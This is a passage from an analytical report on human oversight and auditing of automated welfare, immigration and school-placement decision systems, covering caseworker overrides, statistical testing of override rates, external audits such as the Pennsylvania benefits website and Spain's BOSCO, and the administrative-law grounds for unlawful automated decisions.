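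Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, found that caseworkers who profiled unemployed people were critical of the algorithm but reluctant to overrule it. The ministry could inspect the reasons they typed for each change, and the software displayed a warning that it recorded all changes. They also had little time to think. In 2014 there were 234 unemployed people for each caseworker, and that December the average profiling interview lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each of the 16 questions.

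Earlier research on oversight focused on the mental habits that lead people to rely too much on computers. *How Context Matters*, which also draws on the Polish case, adds four kinds of influence: policy, the organisation, professionalism and the technology. If these matter as much as the Polish evidence suggests, training caseworkers to be more sceptical will achieve little while they have 20 seconds to answer each question.

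The ministry's figures suggest that caseworkers left many unsuitable profiles in place. The ministry estimated that the 2015 change to the formula would move more than 10 per cent of the unemployed to another profile. If only one profile suited each of these people, then at least one of the two formulas was wrong for more than 5 per cent of everyone profiled, a larger share than caseworkers changed. Caseworkers could hardly have detected the quota behind the cut-offs, because nothing in one person's file would have revealed it.

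Not every override corrected a mistake. The ministry's training materials allowed caseworkers to change a profile when a person's attitude did not seem to match their answers, so caseworkers may have replaced some correct profiles on a hunch.

### Changing the answers instead

Override rates count only open disagreement, but Polish caseworkers could also influence the result through the answers they entered, which the unemployed person did not see. The question about what made it difficult to take up work had 22 possible answers, none of which was homelessness or a criminal record. A caseworker told Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska that she ticked "too much competition" for a homeless person who only lacked an address, and "lack of job-seeking skills and self-presentation" if the problem was hygiene. Staff also described making sure that a homeless person ended up in profile III whatever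 the score, which cut that person off from nearly all help, with no right of appeal.

Raso (2017), in *Displacement as Regulation*, studied Ontario's welfare programme, Ontario Works, after it introduced new case management software. Caseworkers learned what to enter so that the decision came closer to their own understanding of the client's needs and of welfare law. Their colleagues knew about this, but managers, auditors and benefit recipients could not see it.

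When the software is wrong, an officer can sometimes bring a decision back within policy by altering an entry. If the city's officer knows that the software wrongly counts the rebate as income, she can leave it out, and the claimant gets the allowance she is entitled to. But the override rate stays at zero and no programmer hears about the fault, so a neighbour with a less experienced officer is still refused. The officer may also misunderstand the law, and an auditor who sees only the altered entry cannot check her reasoning.

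### Accepting and rejecting at the Home Office

The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend which migrants' cases staff should act on next. *Home Office* (2024), a decision by the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), concerns a request for the tool's business rules. The Home Office told the ICO that each rule includes or excludes records according to certain conditions, and that managers can narrow the results. A member of staff then accepts the recommendation if the immigration action is appropriate and rejects it if not. The Home Office says there are no targets for accepting or rejecting recommendations.

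However, rejecting a system's recommendation takes more effort than accepting it. Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment*, based on internal documents that the campaign group obtained after a year of requests, reports that officials have to explain a rejection but not an acceptance. They also have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. The training materials mention deportations, bail conditions and cases under the EU Settlement Scheme, which lets EU citizens stay in the UK after Brexit.

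Explanations are useful because a manager who reads them can find out which business rules are producing bad recommendations. But if officials are asked to explain only why they reject a recommendation, busy officials have a reason to accept it. When they do accept it, there may be no sign that anyone thought about the person's circumstances.

Privacy International's documents show that staff have an incentive to accept recommendations, but the group gives no acceptance or rejection rates, so it is unclear how often staff act on that incentive. Outsiders cannot fully compare the rules with published immigration policy because the ICO upheld the Home Office's decision to withhold some of the details. *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* describes a complaint that Privacy International filed in August 2025 about IPIC and a second tool. According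 to Computer Weekly, the group argued that "design nudges" lead caseworkers to accept recommendations with little scrutiny.

### Advice that matches what people already think

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system's advice despite evidence that the advice is wrong. Researchers have tested it by showing people a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. Some participants believed the prediction came from an algorithm, and others believed it came from a human expert. In two experiments, the researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

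The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. The researchers call this selective adherence. They did not find it when they repeated the test with Dutch civil servants. That test took place shortly after a national scandal over discrimination in childcare benefits, which may have made the civil servants more wary of discriminating.

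Dutch police officers also chose which advice to follow. *‘Just like I thought’* describes an experiment in which they used a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. They trusted and followed recommendations that matched their professional intuition, and explanations of the recommendations did not affect their trust. The American immigration officers who rejected most recommendations to release people, but almost none to detain them, behaved similarly.

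These results are reassuring about whether reviewers blindly follow recommendations, but less so about whether they keep decisions within policy. A reviewer compares a recommendation with what she believes is right, which may differ from the policy. If the city's officers also think that rebates count as income, they will approve every wrongful refusal that results, and an explanation that mentions the rebate will make them more confident.

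Real caseworkers are selective about scores too. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed transcripts of American caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores but disregarded those in the middle. When they disagreed with a score, they said the algorithm overemphasised historical data and particular risk factors. That criticism may be fair, but caseworkers could easily make it whenever a score is inconvenient.

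### Staff who noticed wrong scores

A software fault in Pennsylvania let researchers see whether staff resisted wrong scores in real cases. Call workers at Allegheny County's child welfare hotline use the 1-to-20 risk score described earlier to help decide whether to investigate a call. After the county launched the tool in August 2016, some of its inputs were wrong, partly because database queries mistakenly returned zeros. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores staff should have seen and compared them with the decisions staff made.

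| What staff saw | Calls they investigated |
|---|---|
| Score of 11 to 15, which was too low | almost 60% |
| Score of 11 to 15, which was correct or too high | around 30% |
| "Mandatory" flag, all calls | 66% |
| "Mandatory" flag that should not have appeared | 57% |

Among calls scored 11 to 15, staff were about twice as likely to investigate those whose scores were too low, so they had evidently learned about the risk from something other than the score. Later decisions supported their judgement. Social workers opened a case for more than half of the investigated calls with scores that were too low, and for 15 per cent of the other investigated calls in this range.

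Staff were less successful with scores that were too high. When a family was flagged "mandatory", a call worker could decline to investigate only with a supervisor's approval. Staff overrode mistaken flags slightly more often than flags in general, but they still investigated most of the families flagged by mistake. What the caller said may have justified some of these investigations, whatever the correct score was.

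De-Arteaga and colleagues think staff benefited from still having access to the county's records, which held the correct information, and from having made such decisions before the tool existed. Staff hired after its introduction might do worse. The researchers also suggest that staff might have detected the fault itself if the tool had displayed its inputs. Without that display, staff made better decisions in individual cases, but the fault kept producing wrong scores.

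### Overrides that made things worse

In *Prediction versus Discretion*, Rambjer (2025) found that caseworkers at Sweden's public employment service would on average have done better to follow an algorithm's recommendations. The algorithm recommended whether each unemployed person should search for work alone or get support, such as coaching or training. Rambjer examined 130,705 decisions that 892 caseworkers made in 2022. The booking system assigned people to caseworkers more or less at random, so Rambjer could compare caseworkers who saw similar people.

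Caseworkers could override an algorithm when deciding which jobseekers to leave to search for work alone. If they choose well, most of the people left to search alone should soon find work. The share who did was 1.3 percentage points lower than if caseworkers had strictly followed the algorithm. Only a fifth of caseworkers did better than the algorithm, even though it classified only 68 per cent of outcomes correctly, compared with 57 per cent for random classification. The overrides also directed support away from the people who would have gained most from it.

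These overrides may have complied with policy. The government wanted to prioritize people at risk of long-term unemployment, but caseworkers had discretion and were supposed to consider each person's whole situation. Rambjer suspects that many caseworkers had aims other than helping those most at risk. When they recorded a high chance of finding work as their reason for not offering support, their choices were better than random. They also gave more support to people born in Sweden, which offset the algorithm's tendency to recommend it disproportionately to immigrants. But their overrides lowered employment among the Swedish-born and left it unchanged among immigrants.

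The Swedish and American results are compatible. In Allegheny, staff had correct information that the faulty score lacked, whereas the Swedish algorithm was working as its designers intended. The studies also judged decisions by different standards. De-Arteaga and colleagues compared them mainly with corrected risk scores, and Rambjer used employment.

### What an override rate cannot show

A low override rate can mean that the software is good or that the reviewers are not paying attention. Suppose the city's software makes 10,000 recommendations, each either right or wrong, and officers reject 200 of them. The table shows three ways this could happen.

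| | Good software, careful officers | Bad software, hurried officers | Bad software, officers who reject at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 200 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong ones that officers reject | 180 | 160 | 20 |
| Correct ones that officers reject | 20 | 40 | 180 |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Wrong final decisions | 40 | 1,880 | 1,160 |

Let e be the share of recommendations that are wrong, d the share of wrong ones that officers reject, and f the share of correct ones that they reject. The override rate is r = e × d + (1 − e) × f. The city knows r but not the other three, so it cannot tell which column describes its situation. A high override rate is just as ambiguous, because officers may be rejecting correct recommendations.

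The city could estimate d and f by mixing test claims with known answers into the officers' ordinary work, without sending out any letters for them. Some test claims would carry a wrong recommendation and others a correct one. The share of wrong recommendations that officers reject estimates d, and the share of correct ones they reject estimates f. Then e = (r − f)/(d − f). In the middle column, d is 0.08 and f is 0.005, so e is 0.20, meaning one recommendation in five is wrong. If officers reject at random, d equals f and e can't be calculated, because their overrides contain no information about the software.

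The test claims have to contain the kinds of faults the software really produces, since officers who catch a misplaced decimal point may still miss a rebate. They should also include procedural faults, such as a refusal made without considering the hardship a claimant reported. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that a randomised trial of wrong scores on real families would be unethical. Invented claims avoid that problem, but officers who recognise them may take more care than usual.

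The city could also ask a second officer to decide a sample of real claims without seeing the recommendation. If the two officers often disagree, someone should check those files against the regulations. Records of how long each review took and which documents the officer opened are weaker evidence. An officer can open a file without reading it, although an approval within five seconds is hard to defend as a review.

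### The law on human involvement in the UK

UK law gives people safeguards against automated decisions, but these may not apply if a human reviewer is added. Huq (2026) explains in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* that Article 22C of the UK GDPR, the country's main data protection law, has applied since 5 February 2026 to significant decisions that use personal data and are based solely on automated processing. People affected by such a decision have the right to receive information about it, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it.

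These safeguards do not apply where a person was meaningfully involved, even if the software strongly influenced the result. If the city's officers approve every refusal without looking at the claim, a claimant could argue that Article 22C still applies. The city has a better argument that it does not apply if officers look at each claim briefly, although the claimant may be little better off. An override rate alone would not establish whether officers were meaningfully involved, and the city would hold most of the evidence needed to do so.

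An older legal duty to make reasonable inquiries may apply when officials sign decisions on a system's advice. In *Tameside* (House of Lords, 1976), a newly elected council wanted to keep its grammar schools, and the education secretary ordered it to go ahead with comprehensive schools instead. He doubted that the council could select pupils in time because teachers were threatening not to cooperate, but he had not found out whether it could manage without them. Lord Diplock asked whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it.

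Huq argues that officials who rely on AI have the same duty, and that it can require them to inquire into the system as well as the facts of the case. The more heavily an official relies on a recommendation, the more important it is to know whether the system is suitable and reliable. No court has yet adopted this argument. On this view, a city officer who refuses claims because of the software's income figure would need some basis for trusting that figure, such as the results of testing the software against the regulations.

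The duty is limited, because it is initially for the authority to decide which inquiries to make. A court intervenes only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had enough information, not just because further inquiries would have been sensible. Paul Craig, a scholar of administrative law, questions whether that standard is strict enough for decisions that depend heavily on AI. Huq thinks it is, because information about a system's reliability can become so central to a decision that going ahead without it would be irrational.

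## How are departures found?

An examiner can read a system's rules, run cases through it, or study the decisions it has already made. The city's software has two faults. It counts rent rebates as income, and it closes every case over the income limit before reaching the hardship check. The table shows how well six methods would detect these faults.

| Method | What the examiner needs | Does it find the rebate fault? | Does it find the missing hardship assessment? |
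|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing rules to legal text | The code or a full specification | Yes, because the exclusion has no matching rule | Perhaps not, because the code does contain a hardship rule |
| Test cases with known answers | A way to run the software | Yes, if somebody writes a case with a rebate | Only if the test checks that an officer receives the case |
| Comparison of independent implementations | A second program written from the law | Yes, if the second programmer reads the exclusion correctly | Not if the comparison covers only results |
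| Random case review | Complete files and trained reviewers | Yes, if the sample includes a rebate and the reviewer knows the rule | Yes, if the file records the hardship report |
| Outcome statistics | Data on many decisions | Probably not | Yes, if the number of waivers falls to zero |
| Complaints and appeals | Claimants who know the rules | Yes, if someone challenges the income figure | Yes, if someone knows about the waiver |

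### Reading the rules and running them

Reviewers have to trace the code back to the law as well as the law to the code, or they will miss anything in the code that has no basis in the law, such as Colorado's question about beggars. This work is slow if nobody kept records, as Deloitte found with the Australian penalty software. It is easier in Catala, a programming language in which programmers write code next to the legal text it implements.

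Faults can come from the data even when every business rule is correct. *Evaluation of Controls in Aasara IT Application*, a report by India's national auditor (CAG), examines software that pays welfare pensions. In July 2019, 255 people in one area did not receive their payments because of abnormal changes to their bank account numbers. The auditors found this in a table of deleted records and criticised weak controls on who could change the data.

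A test case pairs a set of facts with the answer that policy requires. To catch the rebate fault, a tester would enter a claimant who earns 1,400 and has a rebate of 200, and expect a grant. The tester has to get that answer from the regulations, because the city's specification omits the exclusion. Writing enough cases by hand is also hard. Twenty yes/no facts about a household can combine in about a million ways, and a fault may affect only a few of those combinations.

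Departures can be found by comparing the system's answers in thousands of cases with those of a second program, written independently but based on the same law. When the two programs disagree, at least one is wrong or the law is unclear, and someone has to read the law to find out which. Agreement is weaker evidence, because both programmers may have made the same mistake. For example, if both work from a city manual that misstates some of the rules, the comparison will miss those errors however carefully they code.

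### Testing a benefits website from outside

Pennsylvania's "Do I Qualify?" website asks people about their household and predicts which benefits they could get. Escher and Banovic (2020), in *Exposing Error in Poverty Management Technology*, tested its answers against the law. The state had refused their request for the code, so they worked from outside, in four steps:

1. They generated test households from the 2017 American Community Survey, which the US Census Bureau runs every year. The survey lacked four of the facts that the website asked for, such as a household's total assets, so they estimated these from other data.
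2. They ran the website. In September 2019 a script filled in the form for 68,983 households and saved the predictions. Each household took 11.5 seconds on average. The script handled no more than ten at once and paused if the site slowed down, because real people were using it.
3. They coded the rules independently. A researcher with degrees in law and computer science went through hundreds of pages of statutes and manuals and turned the eligibility rules into a program. One line, for example, compared the income of a household with an elderly or disabled member with twice the federal poverty guideline.
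4. They compared the two sets of answers. They counted wrong refusals and wrong approvals separately, because a wrong refusal may cost a family a benefit while a wrong approval mostly wastes its time. Then they looked for what the misjudged households had in common.

| Benefit | Households eligible according to the website | According to the researchers' program | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidised child care | 0 | 3,198 to 4,641 | It rejected everyone |
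| Free or cheaper school meals | 4,230 | 3,310 | It accepted 334 ineligible households with six-figure incomes and rejected 16 eligible ones with foster children |
| SNAP food aid | 21,071 | 21,568 to 26,945 | It counted schoolchildren's wages as income |
| Cash assistance | 2,266 | No figure given | It rejected grandparents raising grandchildren |
| Health coverage | 68,603 | No figure given | It sent people over 65 to an insurance marketplace instead of Medicare |

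The child care error was obvious from the results, since some families in Pennsylvania must qualify. The SNAP error took more work to find. In one test household of four, the parents earned $39,000 a year and their 16-year-old son earned $5,000. The limit was $41,200 and the rules exclude the son's wages, but the website rejected the family. When a researcher changed the son's income to zero and left everything else the same, the website accepted them.

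The website also asked whether women and girls aged 10 to 60 had had an operation that prevents pregnancy. Escher and Banovic found no basis for this question in the cash assistance manual. They resubmitted 9,074 households with the answer changed, and the predictions stayed the same, so comparing results alone would not have revealed the question.

The test households resemble Pennsylvania's population rather than the website's users, so these figures are not error rates for those users. The website only makes predictions, and the state decides applications separately. A wrong prediction can still discourage someone from applying, but Escher and Banovic did not measure how often that happened.

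### Who checks the auditor's reading?

The researchers judged the website by their own program, so a mistake in their program could have looked like a mistake on the website. They manually checked ten of the child care rejections and confirmed that their script had recorded the website's answers correctly, but not that they had read the law correctly. Legal training does not guarantee a correct reading, since most of the law students in a bankruptcy experiment that Escher later led replaced a vague standard with a stricter one.

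The state's manual was also misleading. It still described payments to disabled people with extremely low incomes, although the legislature had ended these on 1 August 2019, the month before the test. The researchers noticed and left the programme out. If they had relied on the manual, they would have counted correct refusals as errors.

Escher and Banovic describe the rules they tested as having only one correct interpretation, but they still needed two versions of their program for child care and two for SNAP. For child care, a parent who has found a job but not started it may qualify. For SNAP, the website did not collect information about expenses that can reduce a household's countable income. The stricter SNAP version still accepted 497 households that the website rejected. The generous version accepted thousands more, but these cases are less certain because eligibility depends on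 facts the website did not collect.

The researchers also had to copy one of the website's assumptions. SNAP treats people as one household if they buy and prepare food together, so two households can share a flat. The website did not ask who ate together, and both programs treated everyone at an address as one household. The comparison therefore could not reveal anyone the website rejected because of this assumption. The researchers knew about the problem only because they had read the manual.

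A second lawyer could reduce these risks by coding the rules without seeing the first version. Auditors can also publish their code with its legal source, as Escher and Banovic did for SNAP, so that the agency can point out mistakes. If the auditor and the agency still disagree about what the law means, a court may have to decide.

### How many cases to review

Random case review starts from real decisions, so it can catch bad data and skipped steps as well as faulty code. If a fault affects a share p of all decisions, the chance that n random cases include at least one affected decision is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For a 95 per cent chance, n must be at least ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p).

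| Share of decisions affected | Random cases needed for a 95 per cent chance of seeing one |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

These figures assume that the agency makes far more decisions than it samples. The website's error about foster children affected 16 of the 68,983 test households, so a random sample would need about 12,900 households to have the same chance of including an affected one.

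Reviewers who know where to look need far fewer cases. Suppose a fault affects 1 decision in 1,000 and occurs only in claims with a rent rebate, which make up 1 claim in 50. The fault then affects 1 in 20 rebate claims, so a random sample of 59 of them has about a 95% chance of including at least one affected decision. But reviewers would only choose this sample if they already suspected that rebates were the problem.

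Reviewers also have to recognise the fault. If they recognise a share d of the examples in their sample, the chance of finding the fault falls to 1 − (1 − pd)^n. For a fault that affects 1 decision in 1,000, reviewers who recognise half the examples need 5,990 cases. If they work from a manual that contains the same mistake as the software, d is zero, and they won't find the fault however many cases they review. Services Australia's quality checks missed the unlawful cancellations for much the same reason. Adding one reviewer who works from the regulations would help more than adding thousands of cases to the sample.

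### Patterns in the totals and people who complain

Statistics can reveal a change that no single file would show, such as the halving of releases after American immigration officials altered their software in June 2017. They are less useful for finding a fault that has been there from the start. If the city refuses 2,000 of 10,000 claims and the rebate fault causes 300 of those refusals, the refusal rate is 20 per cent instead of 17, but nobody could tell from that figure that anything was wrong.

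Differences between groups have to be checked against the law. Escher and Banovic point out that the law lets pregnancy affect eligibility, so a gap due to that rule is not evidence of a faulty program.

Outsiders may also struggle to get the data. In October 2021 journalists began asking Sweden's Social Insurance Agency about an algorithm that flagged parents who claimed benefits while caring for sick children. According to Lighthouse Reports, they sent dozens of information requests over the next three years, and the authorities rejected nearly all of them. The journalists eventually obtained an unpublished dataset on thousands of flagged applicants from a supervisory authority.

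Complaints require no access to code or data, but people have to know something is wrong. A claimant who has never heard of the rebate exclusion has no reason to question a refusal, and people who receive too much rarely complain. Pennsylvania's website is even harder to challenge because it issues no official decision and leaves no record. A successful appeal may correct one case and leave the fault in place. The city would learn more if it recorded why each appeal succeeded and searched for other claimants with the same facts.

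### What state auditors have found

State auditors can often see records that claimants and journalists cannot. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Understanding algorithms* (2021) found that government algorithms needed better scrutiny and set out a framework for auditing them. The court's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) applied that framework to nine algorithms. Some only supported officials, for instance by helping to send traffic fines to the right address, while others made decisions partly automatically.

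Six of the nine algorithms in the Netherlands Court of Audit's *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) failed, but this rate cannot be applied to Dutch government algorithms in general because the court used a risk analysis to choose the nine. The rate also doesn't show how many decisions were wrong, because an algorithm can fail a basic requirement, such as keeping data secure, and still decide cases correctly. The court warned that switching an algorithm off has risks. When the Social Insurance Bank stopped using one to assess applications for personal budgets, staff had more manual work and received fewer warnings of possible misuse.

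In October 2024 the court reported that the Dutch government was using or had tested 433 AI systems. Dutch News' *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024) reports that around half had no proper risk assessment and only 5 per cent were in the official register. An auditor who chose systems from the register would have missed most of them.

Official reviews in 2025 and 2026 examined how particular systems reached their results. They found problems including unlawful cancellations under Australia's welfare penalties and swapped formulas in the Dutch probation service's risk tool. An audit that only checked whether each agency had completed a risk assessment would have missed both.

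### BOSCO and the widows' discount

Spain gives a discount on electricity bills to people the law classes as vulnerable consumers. Electricity suppliers check applications with BOSCO, a program belonging to the ministry for ecological transition, and reject applicants based on its result. In 2018 Civio, a foundation that monitors public institutions, asked for the program's source code. Spain's transparency council granted access to the technical specification and test results in February 2019, but not to the code.

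Civio's *Towards transparency of automated decisions* includes the functional analysis and use cases that the ministry released. In 2019, still without the code, Civio reported that BOSCO was denying the discount to people entitled to it. The Supreme Court's ruling in the case, *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025), mentions two of the errors that Civio alleged: BOSCO wrongly refused widows, and it required a form of consent from large families that the regulations did not mention.

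Tahirí Moreno (2025), in *La transparencia algorítmica en la Administración Pública*, argues that proving such errors did not require the code. The conditions for the discount leave no room for judgement, so if a widow shows that she meets them all and BOSCO refuses her, the program is wrong. Tahirí Moreno sees the lack of reasons for BOSCO's refusals, and the fact that no official checked them, as the more serious problem.

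The argument about the widow holds only for faults that somebody has already encountered. Civio also wanted to know whether BOSCO had others. It could not easily test BOSCO with thousands of invented households, as the researchers did in Pennsylvania, because BOSCO is a tool for suppliers rather than a public website. With the code, Civio could look for mistakes that affect rare kinds of household before such a household applies.

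On 11 September 2025 the Supreme Court ordered the government to give Civio the code. It reasoned that when a program decides by itself, the reasons for its decision lie in the parameters its designers chose. Access to the code therefore lets people check whether the program follows the law.

### A river in Gothenburg

A wrong school placement is harder to prove than a wrongly refused discount, because each placement depends on all the others. In spring 2020, the Swedish city of Gothenburg first used an algorithm to place children in schools. Charlotta Kronblad, a researcher and former lawyer whose son was among those children, describes the results in *Algorithmic Rule* (2025), a book from the European think tank FEPS.

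Swedish law gives children the school their parents choose, unless that would deprive another child of a place nearby. If a city uses distance to decide, it must measure the walking or cycling route. Gothenburg's software measured in a straight line, even though a large river divides the city. About a hundred children from one central district were given places at schools on the opposite bank, a journey by tram, bus and boat. Each of them also took a place from a child who lived near that school.

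Parents found the problem by comparing results. The children in Kronblad's son's class had places at eight different schools, and four of them who lived in the same block each had a place at a different school. Kronblad sent the city about 20 emails asking for the algorithm but never received it. She sued in May 2020 and gave the court an analysis of actual placements to show which rule the software must have used.

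An outsider can get strong evidence of which distance Gothenburg's school placement system used by writing one program that uses straight-line distance and another that uses walking distance, then seeing which comes closer to the real placements. But the outsider also needs other families' addresses and preferences, and the number of places at each school. Tahirí Moreno's argument about BOSCO therefore does not apply to Gothenburg, where a family that knew every rule and all its own facts still could not work out its correct placement.

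The court held that Kronblad had to prove that software had made the decisions, and that her analysis was not enough. It did not ask the city for the algorithm, and the higher courts declined to hear her appeals. In March 2021, while the last appeal was pending, the city's own auditors reported that the software had used straight-line distances and had not sufficiently considered parents' wishes. They also found that the school authority had ignored warnings from head teachers and the software's developers. Göteborgs Stad's *Stadsrevisionens granskning av verksamhetsåret 2020 avslutad* (2021) records that the auditors gave the school committee their most serious grade of criticism.

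The auditors also found wrong addresses for some schools, which Kronblad might have missed even with the code, because addresses are data.

The authority had made only a few spot checks before publishing the placements. An external review later in 2020 examined another sample and found that parents, managers and politicians had put improper pressure on staff, but that no child in the sample had wrongly gained a place as a result (Göteborgs Stad, *Extern granskning av arbetet med skolval och skolplaceringar är klar*, 2020). This was evidence against favouritism, but it did not show that the placements followed the law.

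The city offered new places to 450 children whose schools were more than eight kilometres away. About 700 still had to complete lower secondary education at the wrong school, according to FEPS (2025).

### The case for keeping code secret

Before the Supreme Court's ruling, Spain's lower courts refused to release BOSCO's code, partly for security reasons. A government technical report argued that an attacker who studied the code might find a weakness that the ministry did not know about. Staff would probably not notice the attack and would have no repair ready. A successful attack could do serious harm because BOSCO's database records applicants' incomes, their disabilities and whether they are victims of gender-based violence, and the program connects to tax and social security records.

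Spain's Tribunal Supremo accepted that disclosing source code increases the security risk. But the government's own cryptology experts had said this was true of any program, and the court reasoned that a risk common to all programs could not by itself justify keeping the code secret, because then nobody could ever obtain government source code. The judges added that the code contains no applicants' data and that outside experts may find weaknesses early. Spain had already published the code of its Covid contact-tracing app. These are good arguments for a program that applies published rules, but outside scrutiny improves security only if experts examine the code and the ministry fixes what they find.

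The government also relied on copyright. The court gave this argument little weight because the state owned BOSCO and had created it for a public purpose, so it had no sales to lose. A company that licenses the same software to several governments would have a stronger case. The court suggested safeguards such as a confidentiality agreement or a ban on other uses.

An agency could also release only part of the code. As a fallback, Civio had asked for only the code that decides whether someone qualifies, which need not include the code that connects BOSCO to tax records. Civio's *Transparency of public-sector algorithms at stake* (2025) argues that the government had never explained why it could not remove the sensitive parts and release the rest. The court ordered full access, so it did not have to settle this point.

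Agencies that look for fraud also argue that people who know what triggers a check can avoid it. This argument is weak for eligibility rules, which are already public in law. It is more convincing for a model that selects claims for investigation, but it does not justify withholding everything about the model. Sweden's Social Insurance Agency refused to release recent tests of whether its model treated groups fairly. According to Lighthouse Reports, the agency declined to explain how results for characteristics that people cannot control would help anyone evade an investigation.

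At the end of 2025, more than three months after winning in court, Civio still did not have the code. The ruling may help with other systems, though. According to Vink (2026), in *Hidden automated decisions for social services*, the foundation was preparing new requests in August 2026 that would cite the ruling, and its priorities included algorithms in social security and public employment services.

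## When is a departure unlawful?

A public body may do only what the law gives it power to do, whereas a private person may do anything the law does not forbid. In *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2025), the judge in the High Court of South Africa quoted a ruling that officials may "perform no function beyond that conferred upon them by law".

A program has no legal power of its own, so this limit applies to its decisions too. Under the city's regulations, a woman who earns 1,400 and has a rent rebate of 200 "shall" receive the allowance. No law lets the city refuse her, so the program's refusal is ultra vires, whether it comes from a typing error in the code or a secret plan to save money.

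She could ask a court for judicial review. The court would decide whether the city had acted within its powers, not whether she deserved the money. If the decision was unlawful, the court would usually cancel it and tell the city to decide again. A benefits tribunal that hears appeals can often replace the decision with the right one itself.

### Six ways to exceed a power

| Ground | How the city's software could exceed its power | What the city might answer |
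|---|---|---|
| No legal power | It fines people who report a pay rise late, although no law provides for fines | The power to run the scheme includes a power to fine |
| Wrong legal test | It counts rent rebates as income | None, because the regulations exclude them |
| Relevant facts ignored | The claim form has no space to report hardship | Claimants can write a letter, and officers read it |
| Fettered discretion | It refuses everyone over the limit, although officers may waive it | The refusal is provisional, and an officer considers any objection |
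| Improper delegation | The statute tells an officer to decide, but the software decides alone | An officer approved the rules in advance |
| Irrationality | It refuses anyone whose payslip arrives as a blurred scan | Claimants can send a better copy |

To fetter a discretion is to replace it with a fixed rule. In *British Oxygen* (1970), the House of Lords considered a government policy of refusing discretionary grants for industrial equipment that cost less than £25 per item. The company had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders at about £20 each. The judges accepted the policy because an authority with many similar applications may adopt something close to a rule, as long as it will listen to anyone with something new to say. Software that applies a £25 limit can't consider a new argument, so the procedure must give claimants a way to reach someone who can.

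Delegating decisions to a computer causes fewer legal problems where a statute deals with it. In Britain, the Social Security Act 1998 allows a computer to make benefit decisions if an officer is responsible for its operation. The Act settles who may decide, but the computer must still apply the correct legal test.

A claimant who proves one of these grounds may still get no remedy. In England, a court must normally refuse a remedy if the outcome would very probably have been much the same without the error. That rule should not prevent the woman facing eviction from getting a remedy, since an officer might have waived the limit.

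### Policies that are not law

Guidance is not law, so a decision that contradicts it may still be within the body's statutory powers. British courts have developed a separate principle for these cases. In *Lumba*, the case about the unpublished detention policy, Lord Dyson said that people have a right to have their cases considered under whatever lawful policy the government has adopted. He also said that an unpublished policy must allow exceptions and must not contradict a published one. The government must also publish a policy that will guide discretionary decisions if the people affected have a right to make representations.

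On that reasoning, a cut-off in software can be a policy that the government has to publish. If the city's program recommended a hardship waiver only for claimants with at least three months of rent arrears, people would need to know about that cut-off to argue sensibly for a waiver.

In *Mandalia* (2015), the Supreme Court extended the principle to people who had never heard of the policy. An Indian student who applied to stay in the UK had to show that he had held enough money for 28 days, but his bank statement covered only 22. The Home Office had instructed caseworkers to ask for missing statements in such cases, but it refused him without asking. He did not know about the instruction and so could not have relied on it, but the court held that the refusal was unlawful because officials must follow their policy unless they have a good reason not to. A program that refused every incomplete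 application immediately would break the same instruction each time.

American courts reach similar results through the Accardi doctrine, which requires agencies to follow their own regulations. Joseph Accardi had asked the government not to deport him, and the regulations left that decision to an appeals board. He alleged that before the board ruled, the Attorney General had circulated a list of "unsavory characters" to deport that included his name. In 1954 the Supreme Court held that the Attorney General could not dictate the board's decision while those regulations stood, and that Accardi should have a chance to prove his allegation.

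The doctrine gives much less protection against breaches of a staff manual. In *Schweiker v. Hansen* (1981), a Social Security official wrongly told a woman that she did not qualify for a benefit and, contrary to the agency's manual, did not advise her to apply in writing. She lost about a year of payments. The Supreme Court held that the manual had no legal force. An American claimant who shows only that software departed from a manual may therefore lose where a British claimant would win.

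American agencies must usually publish a proposed binding rule and consider the public's comments before adopting it. If a new formula in an agency's software changes what people receive, claimants can argue that the formula is a rule and that the agency skipped these steps.

### Three American judgments on care

That argument succeeded in Arkansas. Bradley Ledgerwood has cerebral palsy and needs help to eat, dress and move. *Challenging the Use of Algorithm-driven Decision-making in Benefits Determinations*, by Brown, Richardson and colleagues, reports that the state had paid for 56 hours of care a week based on a nurse's assessment, then adopted a formula that cut this to 32 although Ledgerwood's condition had not changed. The table compares this case with two other Medicaid cases.

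| Case | What the law required | What the system did | Ground | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Arkansas v. Ledgerwood* (2017–2018) | Public notice of new rules | Replaced nurses' judgement about hours of care with a formula | The state had not given proper notice of the change | Stop using the formula until the state adopts it properly |
| *K.W. v. Armstrong* (Idaho, 2016) | Due process before the state cuts a benefit | Calculated care budgets from poor data | The budgets were arbitrary and people could not challenge them properly | Correct the tool |
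| *A.M.C. v. Smith* (Tennessee, 2024) | A check of every route to eligibility before coverage ends, and a fair hearing | Ended coverage without reliably making that check | Medicaid law, due process and disability law | A declaration that the state had broken the law, with further remedies to follow |

Ledgerwood's lawyers did not have to prove that 32 hours was too few. This made the case easier to win but limited what it achieved, because a state that loses for lack of notice can publish a proposal, hear objections and adopt the same formula.

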